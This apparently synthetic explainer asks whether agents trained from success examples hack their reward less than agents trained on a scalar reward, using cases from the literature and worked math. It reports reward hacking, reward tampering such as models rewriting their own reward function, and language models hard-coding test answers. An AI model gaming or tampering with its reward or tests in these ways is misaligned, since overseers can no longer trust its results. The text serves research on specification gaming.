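# Are agents trained from examples of the desired outcome less prone to reward hacking than agents trained on a scalar reward?

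## What reward hacking is and how agents can be trained from examples

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program (the agent) by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. A designer who wants some behaviour therefore has to write a rule that assigns numbers to behaviour, and such rules often have gaps. Reward hacking occurs when an agent uses a gap in the rule to collect a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

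The designer can instead show the agent what success looks like, using a picture of the goal, a set of finished outcomes, or recordings of an expert at work. The training method then infers what the examples have in common. Some researchers have hoped that this leaves less room for reward hacking.

### States, policies and returns

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of a boat or the joint angles of a robot arm. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each possible action. A *scalar reward* is a single number that the agent receives at each step. Training aims to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of these numbers with later ones counting for less. If the discount factor is $\gamma$, somewhere between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value:

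$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Take a toy boat race with four states: Start, Lagoon, Finish and Dock. From Start the boat can go to Finish, which pays 10 points once, and then it sits in Dock for ever and earns nothing. Or it can go to Lagoon and stay there, which pays 2 points at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, racing returns $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Circling in the lagoon returns $2 \times (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots) = 18$. An agent that maximises the return will circle. (With $\gamma$ below 0.8 it would race, because the lagoon's points would come too late to matter.)

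The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action, again with later visits discounted. Scaled to add up to 1, the racing policy's occupancy is 0.10 for Start, 0.09 for Finish and 0.81 for Dock. The circling policy's is 0.10 for Start and 0.90 for Lagoon. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this to write the return as an average of the reward $R$ over the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ of a policy $\pi$:

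$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

In the toy race this gives $0.09 \times 10 = 0.9$ for racing and $0.90 \times 2 = 1.8$ for circling, one tenth of the earlier figures because of the scaling. The formula separates where an agent spends its time from how much reward it gets there. A hand-written reward sets only the amount of reward, while some example-based methods instead act on where the agent spends its time.

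### The boat and the brick

The toy race simplifies a real case. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they used it as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could keep turning in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20 percent more, on average, than human players.

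The score was a *proxy*, the objective that training optimises, as opposed to what the designer wants. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designer did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for the same thing. It traces the CoastRunners failure to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it can start learning before it ever completes the task. Shaping can change which policy gets the most reward. It is safe if it takes a special form that, roughly, subtracts as much reward for losing progress as it adds for making progress, so that going in a circle adds nothing.

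A *success example* is a state in which the task is already done, without the steps that led there. For CoastRunners, it would have been a screen from the end of a race, showing the boat across the line and preferably its finishing place. Circling in the lagoon would never produce that screen. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states, usually with actions, of an expert doing the task, so it would have shown a whole race. OpenAI predicted at the time that an agent that learned to imitate people would try to complete the course, because most people do, but it reported no experiment to test this.

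The other standard case is from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), which trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The simplest reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. With both bricks on the table, random movement almost never produces a stack, so the agent had nothing to learn from and made no progress. The researchers added intermediate rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for raising it at least 3 cm above the table, along with further terms that grew as the distances involved shrank.

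The partial rewards eventually worked, but several earlier versions went wrong. One agent flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Another held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe the flipping case as one where the agent was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face, which turning the brick upside down raises without any stacking. They point out that a fuller rule would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

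A photograph of a red brick seated on a blue one meets all of these conditions without anyone having to list them. *Acquiring Target Stacking Skills by Goal-Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used roughly this format, giving its agent an image of a finished block structure to reproduce.

Popov and colleagues also started practice runs from states along the path of a controller that could already do the task. From those starting points, a reward given only for stacked bricks was enough for every agent to learn a robust policy within a million steps. The agents no longer needed intermediate rewards, which they could have exploited by flipping the brick. But a hand-written check still decided whether the bricks were stacked, so the result shows that examples can help agents learn from a simple reward, but not that examples can replace it.

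### How common it still is

Similar cases still occur. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. Six concern flawed reward or score functions, six concern loopholes in the environment, and six concern foundation models, the large models that learn from internet-scale data. In one of the 26 accounts, agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that regenerate. The agents repeatedly let the shields recover and shot at them again instead of finishing off the enemy.

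The collection is curated, so it shows that the problem recurs across fields and methods, but not how often. According to Dharna and colleagues, experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest thing to a rate, an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which five of nine settings with deliberately constructed proxy rewards produced reward hacking. That figure depends heavily on which proxies the experimenters chose. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue". Language models that hard-code the answers to programming tests are another example of it.

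### Tampering and goal misgeneralisation

The CoastRunners agent earned its points within the rules of the game and did not alter the score counter. *Reward tampering*, by contrast, is interference with the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly exclude gaming a reward function from the term. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, including the feedback that trains it, or with the information the function receives about the world. One of their examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set the score directly.

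FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic checker scores them. According to one of its developers, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the system found where the correct answer was stored in memory and altered it to make it easier to match. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. The rate was below one percent and the training sequence was artificial, but neither retraining on honest behaviour nor harmlessness training eliminated the tampering.

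Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the boundary between tampering and other reward hacking imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise every kind of tampering whose effects show up in the state. The distinction is still useful when comparing rewards with examples, because examples do not obviously help against tampering. A goal photograph is stored in a computer's memory just as a score is, and an agent that can overwrite one can presumably overwrite the other.

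*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different problem, in which the reward is right but the agent learns another goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. The simplest example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the end and missed the coin. The agent failed less often when more of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

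Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had an expert bot to follow during training. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and accumulated more and more negative reward on the same measure that had been used to train it. The sign of the reward gives a practical way to distinguish this failure from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task.

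Examples can lead to the same failure. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten example dialogues that showed it asking the user for the values of the unknowns in an expression and then evaluating it. Every dialogue had exactly two unknowns. When given $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded "What's 6?" before answering. The ten dialogues were equally consistent with asking only for missing values and with always asking something first.

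### Four ways to train from examples

In *goal-conditioned reinforcement learning*, the user supplies a goal state, perhaps as coordinates or an image, and the agent learns to reach whichever goal it is given. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, gives the typical reward, which is 0 if the new state lies within a set tolerance of the goal and −1 otherwise. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for this approach on the grounds that in some problems only reaching the goal matters, and maximising designed rewards often fails to achieve that.

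In *reward learning from success examples*, the user supplies examples of states in which the task is done. The agent learns to act so that a classifier trained on those states predicts success. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) describes one such method.

*Adversarial imitation* requires demonstrations from an expert. A classifier called the *discriminator* learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as "fooling" the discriminator. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) describes the aim as bringing the agent's occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, close to the expert's. An exact match would be useless in a large environment, because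 a finite set of recordings misses most states and the agent would have to avoid every state they miss.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* also starts from demonstrations, but it infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. An agent can then train on that reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so the demonstrations alone do not determine which one the method recovers.

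These families differ in what counts as doing well. Under a *maximising objective*, more time in the highest-scoring states is always better. Under a *matching objective*, the agent does best when its distribution of behaviour equals that of the examples, so it does worse if it spends more time in a state than they do. In the toy race, the recorded boats spend no time in the lagoon, so an agent trained to match them does worse with every step it spends there, however many points it collects.

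It also matters whether the learned judge, which may be a reward, a classifier or a discriminator, is updated during the agent's training. A *frozen judge* stays fixed, so the agent can keep exploiting any mistake in it. An *updated judge* keeps learning from the agent's recent behaviour and may give an exploit a lower score once the agent starts to use it.

### Why examples might help, and the obvious doubt

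Intuitively, training from examples should reduce reward hacking, because examples show the outcome itself and contain no bonus points to exploit. If the designer of the toy race gives a reward of 1 for every step in Finish or Dock and 0 elsewhere, racing scores 0.9 on the scaled measure and circling scores 0.

But the agent still needs some way to judge whether a state resembles the examples. Suppose a learned classifier gives finished states a score of $p$ and the lagoon a score of $q$. Racing spends 0.9 of its discounted time in finished states and circling spends 0.9 in the lagoon, so circling scores higher only if $q$ is larger than $p$, and small classifier errors would do no damage. If the finish line is instead ten steps away and the lagoon is still one step away, racing spends only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ of its discounted time in finished states, and circling scores higher once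 $q$ exceeds about 39 percent of $p$. The longer the real task takes, the more attractive a *false positive* becomes, meaning a state that is scored as success although the task is not done.

Judges do make such mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human evaluators' comparisons of video clips of its attempts. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The single camera angle misled the evaluators, even though they understood grasping far better than a classifier could from a few hundred photographs. OpenAI raised a related worry that a neural network used as a learned reward might assign high reward in "unnatural" regions that correspond to no sensible goal.

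Examples also don't necessarily protect an agent that later trains on a score. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that first imitated human players from online videos and then trained on a reward for obtaining items. It found a glitch in the recipe book that registered an item as obtained although the agent had not crafted it. A version that had imitated only the opening minutes of human games, which contain many examples of correct crafting, did not end up exploiting the glitch. This is some evidence that examples help when they cover the specific skill the task requires, though the researchers offered that explanation only as a hypothesis.

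### What "less prone" can mean

The claim that one kind of training is less prone to reward hacking can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others.

It can mean that no exploit exists at the optimum, so the policy with the best possible score does the task. This is a claim about the objective, which we can sometimes settle by analysis. In the first version of the toy race with a classifier, $q < p$ is enough to make it true. Skalse and colleagues set a stricter standard because real training rarely reaches the optimum. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

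An agent may also hack less because training rarely finds the exploits that exist. Whether training finds them depends on the strength of the search as well as on the objective, so the advantage may not last. Dharna and colleagues report an agent for NetHack, a dungeon game, whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. It registered success 40 percent of the time, an unprecedented rate, but it was staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. It then waited until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance, which satisfied the game's success check. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this exploit. So if an example-trained agent shows no hacking, the reason may be that its examples are good or that its learning algorithm is weak, and a single training run is often not enough to tell which.

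Finally, it can mean that agents find exploits but the exploits do less harm. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this against a base policy, a reasonable existing behaviour under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. They count optimising the proxy as reward hacking only if the agent ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition. By this standard, an agent that exploits a quirk of its judge is not reward hacking if it still does the job better than the base policy did. A boat that circles in flames very probably does count as reward hacking. Applying the definition requires knowing the true reward, which experimenters can often write down for a simulated benchmark but which designers of real systems are generally assumed to be unable to specify.

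## How success examples define a reward: recursive classification of examples

A designer who cannot write down the true reward can often still recognise a finished task. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov introduce a method that relies on this ability, *recursive classification of examples* (RCE). It needs no written reward, only success examples from the user. The user may have reached those states by means the agent lacks, such as a second arm. Eysenbach (2021), in *Recursive Classification*, a blog post on the same work, adds that the user can even be bad at the task, as long as they can pick out the few moments when they solved it.

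In one test task, a robotic hand must pick up a hammer and drive a nail into a board. Earlier researchers used a reward with separate terms for the distance from hand to hammer, the distance from hammer to nail, and whether the nail was in. The brick-stacking agents of Popov and colleagues exploited partial rewards of this kind. RCE needs only observations of the world with the nail already in the board.

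### What the agent maximises

The researchers call the problem *example-based control*. The environment has states, actions and rules for what follows what, but no reward. Let $e = 1$ mean that a state solves the task. The agent should maximise the probability of success at a randomly drawn future step, where nearer steps are more likely to come up:

$$p^\pi(e_{t+}=1 \mid s_t, a_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[p(e=1 \mid s_{t+k})\big]$$

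This is the share of its discounted time that the agent spends in states that solve the task, with doubtful states counting for less. In the toy boat race it again comes to 0.9 for racing and 0 for circling. It is a maximising objective, and it equals ordinary reinforcement learning with $p(e=1 \mid s)$ as the reward. The difficulty is that nobody knows $p(e=1 \mid s)$. The agent has only the success examples and a record of its own experience. (With a single success example, the problem becomes one of reaching a goal state.)

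### The three terms of the loss

Most earlier methods first learn a reward from the examples and then run reinforcement learning on it. RCE instead trains one classifier, $C(s,a)$, to predict from a state and an action whether success will follow. Ordinary supervised learning would do if someone had marked every past state with what it led to. Nobody has, so the method makes up the missing labels from its own predictions. It maximises

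$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[\log C(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{experience}}\big[\gamma w \log C(s,a) + \log(1 - C(s,a))\big]$$

where $w$ is the ratio $C/(1-C)$ at the next state, averaged over the actions the agent might take there.

The first term pushes $C$ towards 1 on the success examples, and the last pushes it towards 0 on everything in the agent's experience. The middle term pushes it back up, and pushes harder the more promising the next state looks. Predictions of success therefore spread backwards, one step at a time, from the examples to the states that lead to them. Using the current estimate for the next step as a training target for this one is called *bootstrapping*, and most reinforcement learning relies on it.

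The success probability is the ratio $C/(1-C)$. A boat in Dock is certain to be in a successful state from then on, so its ratio is 1 and $C$ is 0.5. A boat at Start that is about to race has a ratio of 0.9, so $C$ is about 0.47. The policy learns to pick the actions with the highest $C$, the agent collects more experience, and the cycle repeats.

### The reward that remains

Suppose a table stores a separate value of $C$ for every state and action. For one entry, the success examples contribute a label of 1 with weight $(1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s)$. Bootstrapping contributes another label of 1 with weight $\gamma w$, and the last term contributes a label of 0 with weight 1. The best value of $C$ is the weighted average of these labels:

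$$C = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s) + \gamma w}{(1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s) + \gamma w + 1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{C}{1-C} = (1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s) + \gamma w$$

The right-hand equation is the update rule of *value iteration*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly sets the value of each state to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The immediate reward is $(1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s)$. So the agent does train on a scalar reward, although nobody wrote it down and no part of the program outputs it. Value iteration converges, so RCE also converges in the tabular case. This proof covers average updates to a table, but the experiments used neural networks.

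*Contrastive Example-Based Control* (Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a state's reward is proportional to its frequency among the success examples divided by its frequency in the agent's data. Under this assumption, any set of success examples implicitly defines a reward function. One can also turn a non-negative reward function into a set of success examples by sampling states in proportion to their reward.

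Examples therefore offer no protection merely because of their format. The original points in the toy race were 10 for Finish and 2 per step for Lagoon. If the agent's data cover all states evenly, a set with five pictures of Finish for every picture of Lagoon defines the same reward up to scale, and the agent will circle just as it did before. No designer would choose those pictures on purpose, but one mislabelled picture in six would be enough. (Pictures of boats in Dock would help a great deal, because a boat that had finished would then go on earning reward.)

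### What the experiments measured

The experiments compared RCE with other methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks, including opening a drawer, closing a box and hammering a nail, with 200 success examples for each. The other methods included several that learn a reward first, and SQIL, which is simpler and assigns a reward of 1 to the example states and 0 to all others. RCE did best on every task. On hammering and on picking an object from a bin, none of the other methods made any progress. In further tests, 20 examples were about as good as 200 for pushing a puck, and a single example was enough for opening a drawer.

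Three more tasks used camera images. In one, the robot had to reach an object whose size changed between attempts, so it could never recreate an example picture exactly. RCE still learned to reach the object, which suggests that the classifier had learned something more general than the individual pictures. On image versions of the harder tasks, RCE and all the other methods failed.

These results all measure task performance. In the drawer task, for example, the score was how far the drawer opened. The researchers did not look for policies that satisfied the classifier in unintended ways, and some of their scores could not have revealed one. In the task of clearing an object off a table, they made the success examples by deleting the object from the scene, and the evaluation counted the object as cleared if it was out of sight. An agent that knocked the object off the table would have matched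 the success examples and passed the evaluation.

Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, later trained agents on several of the same tasks and examined their behaviour as well as their scores. On the door and hammer tasks, the agents earned high returns by exploiting bugs in the simulator. They hit the door handle without grasping it and threw the hammer. The team judged that these movements would almost certainly damage a real environment.

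This is reward hacking by agents that had seen only examples. A picture of a nail in a board looks the same whether the hand swung the hammer or threw it. The team fixed the problem by changing the action space rather than the examples. The agents now commanded small changes of position instead of absolute positions, and they learned more careful movements. We cannot tell from the returns reported in 2021 whether the earlier agents had done something similar.

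Ablett and colleagues also question how much of RCE's advantage came from its recursive loss. RCE used *n-step returns*, training targets computed from several future steps, but the 2021 version of SQIL did not. When they added n-step returns to SQIL in the original code, it performed almost identically to RCE. A version of SQIL with its original squared-error loss did better than both on average. The 2021 results are therefore good evidence that agents can learn from success examples, but weaker evidence for using a recursive loss to do so.

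Eysenbach and his co-authors report another limitation, which is that the classifier is poorly calibrated even when the policy is good. If it predicts a success probability of 0.8, the agent's actual success rate may not be 80 percent. The policy can still work well, because it only needs the classifier to rank actions correctly. But a designer could not safely use the predicted probabilities to check whether the agent had done the task.

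### Why examples alone do not fix the reward

Even a perfect classifier would need information that success examples do not contain. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(e=1 \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid e=1)\; p(e=1)}{p(s)}$$

where $p(s)$ is how often the user visited state $s$, successfully or not. The examples show how successes are distributed over states, which is $p(s \mid e=1)$. They show nothing about $p(s)$, because the user left out the visits that failed. The overall success rate $p(e=1)$ is also unknown, but it scales every state's reward equally and does not affect which policy is best.

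The researchers illustrate this with a robot that puts objects away on shelves. Suppose 80 percent of the examples show the high shelf and 20 percent the low one. If the user visited the shelves in the same proportions, the ratio $p(s \mid e=1)/p(s)$ is 1 for both shelves and they score equally. If the user instead visited the high shelf 20 percent of the time and the low one 80 percent, the ratios are $0.8/0.2 = 4$ and $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, so the high shelf scores 16 times higher. The examples are identical in both cases, and collecting more would not help because it would only improve the estimate of the 80/20 split.

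By default, RCE takes $p(s)$ from the agent's own data, which amounts to assuming that the user moves around as the agent does. A person tends to use shelves at eye level, while a robot may spend more of its time near the floor. The robot would then favor high shelves, even if they are much harder for it to reach. With a 16-fold difference and the discount factor of 0.99 used in most of the experiments, it would accept about 275 extra steps to reach the high shelf, more than a whole episode in any of the tasks. The researchers report that RCE can work even when its assumption is false. They also point out that earlier methods, including those that train a success classifier separately, depend on similar unstated assumptions.

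One solution is to train on failures as well as successes. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a robot's own attempts, each labelled at the end as a success or a failure. The model learns the probability of eventual success at every intermediate moment, using much the same bootstrapping as RCE. Because the data include failed attempts, no one has to guess how often each state leads to failure. However, something must judge every attempt, and a wrong judgement would carry over directly into the reward.

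Wu and colleagues noticed a loophole in their reward before training on it. If the agent receives the predicted probability of success as its reward at each step, longer attempts collect more reward, because every extra step adds a positive number. They therefore subtract 1, which makes the reward negative at every step until the predicted probability reaches 1. On real robots, they also compared a frozen version of the model with one that they kept updating on the policy's latest attempts. In unfamiliar conditions, the updated version raised success rates by 15 to 20 percent over the frozen one. This again measures task performance, but it suggests that a reward model works better when it is updated as the agent's behaviour changes.

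### Assuming the worst about the user

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov also propose a more cautious answer, which is to train the agent against the least favourable assumption about the user's visits. Leaving out the constant $p(e=1)$, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{p(s)} \sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\, \frac{p(s \mid e=1)}{p(s)}$$

where $\mu_\pi$ is the agent's occupancy measure over states. Suppose there are two success states, A and B, and each makes up half of the examples. If the agent always goes to A, the worst case is that the user was always at A too. Half of the successes at a place where the user spent all their time is unimpressive, and the agent scores $1 \times 0.5/1 = 0.5$. If the agent divides its time equally between A and B, no assumption about the user can push its score below 1.

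In general, the worst-case $p(s)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\mu_\pi(s)\,p(s \mid e=1)}$. Substituting it back shows that the agent should maximise

$$\sum_s \sqrt{\mu_\pi(s)\; p(s \mid e=1)} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}H^2$$

Here $H^2 = \sum_s \big(\sqrt{\mu_\pi(s)} - \sqrt{p(s \mid e=1)}\big)^2$ is the *squared Hellinger distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero only when they are equal. Going only to A gives $\sqrt{1 \times 0.5} = 0.707$, and matching both gives $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 1$. These are the square roots of the worst-case scores, so they rank policies in the same order. Being cautious about the user therefore changes the objective from maximising to matching the distribution $p(s \mid e=1)$.

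When visits are split evenly, A and B each have a reward of 1. Under plain maximisation, the agent then scores 1 whether it always goes to A, divides its time equally, or does anything in between. It has no reason to avoid concentrating on a single state, which is a problem if that state turns out to be a mistake.

Under matching, by contrast, the reward for a state depends on how much the agent already visits it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes the general case, in which the objective is some function of the occupancy measure and the slope of that function takes the place of a fixed reward. For the Hellinger score, the slope is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{p(s \mid e=1)/\mu_\pi(s)}$, which falls as the agent spends more time in $s$. Repeatedly returning to one good-looking state therefore becomes less rewarding the more the agent exploits it.

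It still has some value, however. In the toy race with one lagoon picture for every five of the finish line, the maximising agent circles in every run. The best policy under the Hellinger score races in a third of runs and circles in the rest, because the agent can stay in the lagoon but can only pass through Finish. Matching limits how far the agent exploits a bad example, but it also gives the agent a reason to reproduce that example.

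RCE already tends towards matching if it keeps collecting data. In a small navigation test with two groups of success states, an agent trained on a fixed, uniform dataset went straight to the nearer group. When the researchers collected new data from the current policy during training, the agent learned to visit both groups. This is probably because visiting a state often makes it more common in the agent's data, which raises the assumed $p(s)$ and lowers the state's reward. The theoretical support is weak, because the researchers prove that an exact match is a stable point only if the agent can spend every step in success states, which is impossible in most environments, and they do not prove that training reaches that point.

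### Whether the hackability theorem reaches matching

Skalse and colleagues give a general reason to distrust any reward that only approximates the true one. In symbols, their condition for two rewards to be hackable on a set of policies is that the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the returns under the two rewards. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

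If the robot can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. One policy might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with probability 0.5. The first scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the second scores higher on the true reward, 1.5 to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a set of policies includes all small variations of some policy, any pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them scores every policy the same. This holds even among nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

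Within any finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that this result fails when the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line.

The theorem applies directly to RCE's implicit reward. In the shelf example, suppose both shelves are really equally good and the robot drops half of the objects it lifts to the high one. Under the mistaken reward, trying the high shelf scores $0.5 \times 16 = 8$ and using the low shelf reliably scores 1. Under the true reward, the scores are 0.5 and 1.

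The theorem's proof does not cover matching objectives, because it depends on the return being linear in how often the agent visits each state, and the Hellinger score contains a square root. But the definition can still be applied to a matching score, and a simple case satisfies it. As before, A and B are both worth 1. An agent that always goes to A has a true reward of 1 and a Hellinger score of 0.707. An agent that spends 45 percent of its time at A, 45 percent at B and the rest in states worth 0 has a true reward of 0.9 and a Hellinger score of 0.95. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the Hellinger score but lowers the true reward.

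This is probably typical. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the theorem again without using linearity. One step of the proof is that if some small change of policy raises one score and lowers the other, the two scores must disagree about some pair of policies. This step requires only that the scores be smooth, and the Hellinger score is smooth as long as the agent visits every example state at least occasionally. But the full proof uses further properties of ordinary returns, and neither work extends the theorem to matching.

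If the agent's occupancy exactly equals the distribution of the examples, its average true reward is guaranteed to equal theirs, whatever the true reward is. An agent that maximises a proxy reward has no such guarantee, because its best policy may concentrate on the state where the proxy is most wrong. For true rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the difference between the agent's average and the examples' average to $\sqrt{1-b^2}$ when the Hellinger score is $b$. A score of 0.99 limits the difference to 0.14, so the guarantee is useful only when the match is very close. An agent that must first travel to a success state can never match the examples perfectly.

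Laidlaw and colleagues, who consider the condition of Skalse and colleagues too restrictive, tested a related idea on reward hacking itself. They trained agents on flawed proxies with a penalty for moving their occupancy away from that of a base policy. In a traffic simulator whose proxy was average speed, agents without the penalty learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could move freely. Their true reward was −57.4 thousand, compared with −2.3 thousand for the base policy and −1.2 thousand for agents with the penalty. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the true reward was −599 thousand without the penalty, −73 thousand for the base policy and −48 thousand with the penalty.

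Penalising differences in individual actions instead of occupancy did no better than the base policy on the insulin task, since slightly different doses can add up to very different glucose levels. These results use the best penalty strength that the team tried, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to estimate. The penalties also kept agents close to ordinary behaviour, not to examples of success. Even so, the results are more direct evidence than the RCE experiments that controlling where an agent spends its time can reduce hacking.

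### When the agent overestimates its prospects

An agent can also go wrong when its examples are good and the reward they define is correct. Training relies on estimates of future reward, so the agent may seek out states whose value is overestimated. Ablett and colleagues found this in agents trained with SQIL's rewards and squared-error loss. No state should be worth more than a success example, since at best it leads to one. But the training targets come from the network's own predictions, which can be far too high for unfamiliar situations, and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states.

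The agents also practised simpler tasks, such as reaching, grasping and lifting, each defined by its own examples. This helped them explore, but the more varied data made the overestimation worse. In one task a simulated arm had to unstack two blocks and then restack them, and in another it had to fit a block into a slot with less than a millimetre to spare. Partway through training, some agents valued certain situations more highly than finished tasks and sought those instead, such as grasping both blocks at once or almost inserting the wrong block.

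The remedy was to penalise value estimates outside the possible range:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(Q(s,a) - Q_{\max},\, 0\big)^2 + \max\big(Q_{\min} - Q(s,a),\, 0\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of an action, $Q_{\max}$ is the average estimated value of the success examples, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest value the rewards allow. With this penalty, the agents learned to solve both tasks consistently. Two existing ways of restraining value estimates did not work at all in the team's comparison. Overestimation is not always a serious problem, since the agents still performed reasonably well on several robot-hand tasks where the estimates were far too high.

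RCE avoids this error because its target for an ordinary state, $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$, is always below 1, the target for a success example. It still did worse than SQIL on almost all of the tasks, even when SQIL had no penalty.

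## Reaching a shown goal state: goal-conditioned training and the cloth-draping robot

When the user supplies a single success example, the agent's task becomes reaching that one state, and the outcome depends heavily on how the user describes that state. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to drape a cloth over a box. The arm began each attempt holding the cloth above the box and had to lay it down without crumpling it. For comparison, the team trained one version on a hand-written reward based on the straight-line distance from the gripper to a goal position. This version could observe only the gripper's position. It learned to move the gripper in a straight line to the right place, but the cloth did not end up draped over the box.

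According to the team, no straight path can drape the cloth, and any detour lowered this reward. But an agent rewarded only for having its gripper in the right place would also take the shortest path there. The main problem was probably that neither the reward nor the observations included the cloth, so nothing in training distinguished a draped cloth from a crumpled one.

Because the team wrote the distance by hand, the baseline tests an incomplete description of a goal, not a goal-conditioned algorithm. Robots trained with a success classifier on camera images did drape the cloth, but the team changed the reward and the observations together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

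An image of the draped cloth would have contained the missing information, but a goal image can also specify too much. In another of the team's tasks, the arm had to put a book into any of the empty slots on a shelf. The success examples showed books in different slots, and the trained robot usually chose the nearest. A single goal image would show the book in one slot, and Singh and colleagues point out that a robot trained to reproduce it would always use that slot, wherever the arm started. They did not train such a robot to test this. It would probably waste effort rather than hack its reward, since a book in the pictured slot is still on the shelf. But if another book already filled that slot, no placement would match the image.

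### A policy that takes the goal as input

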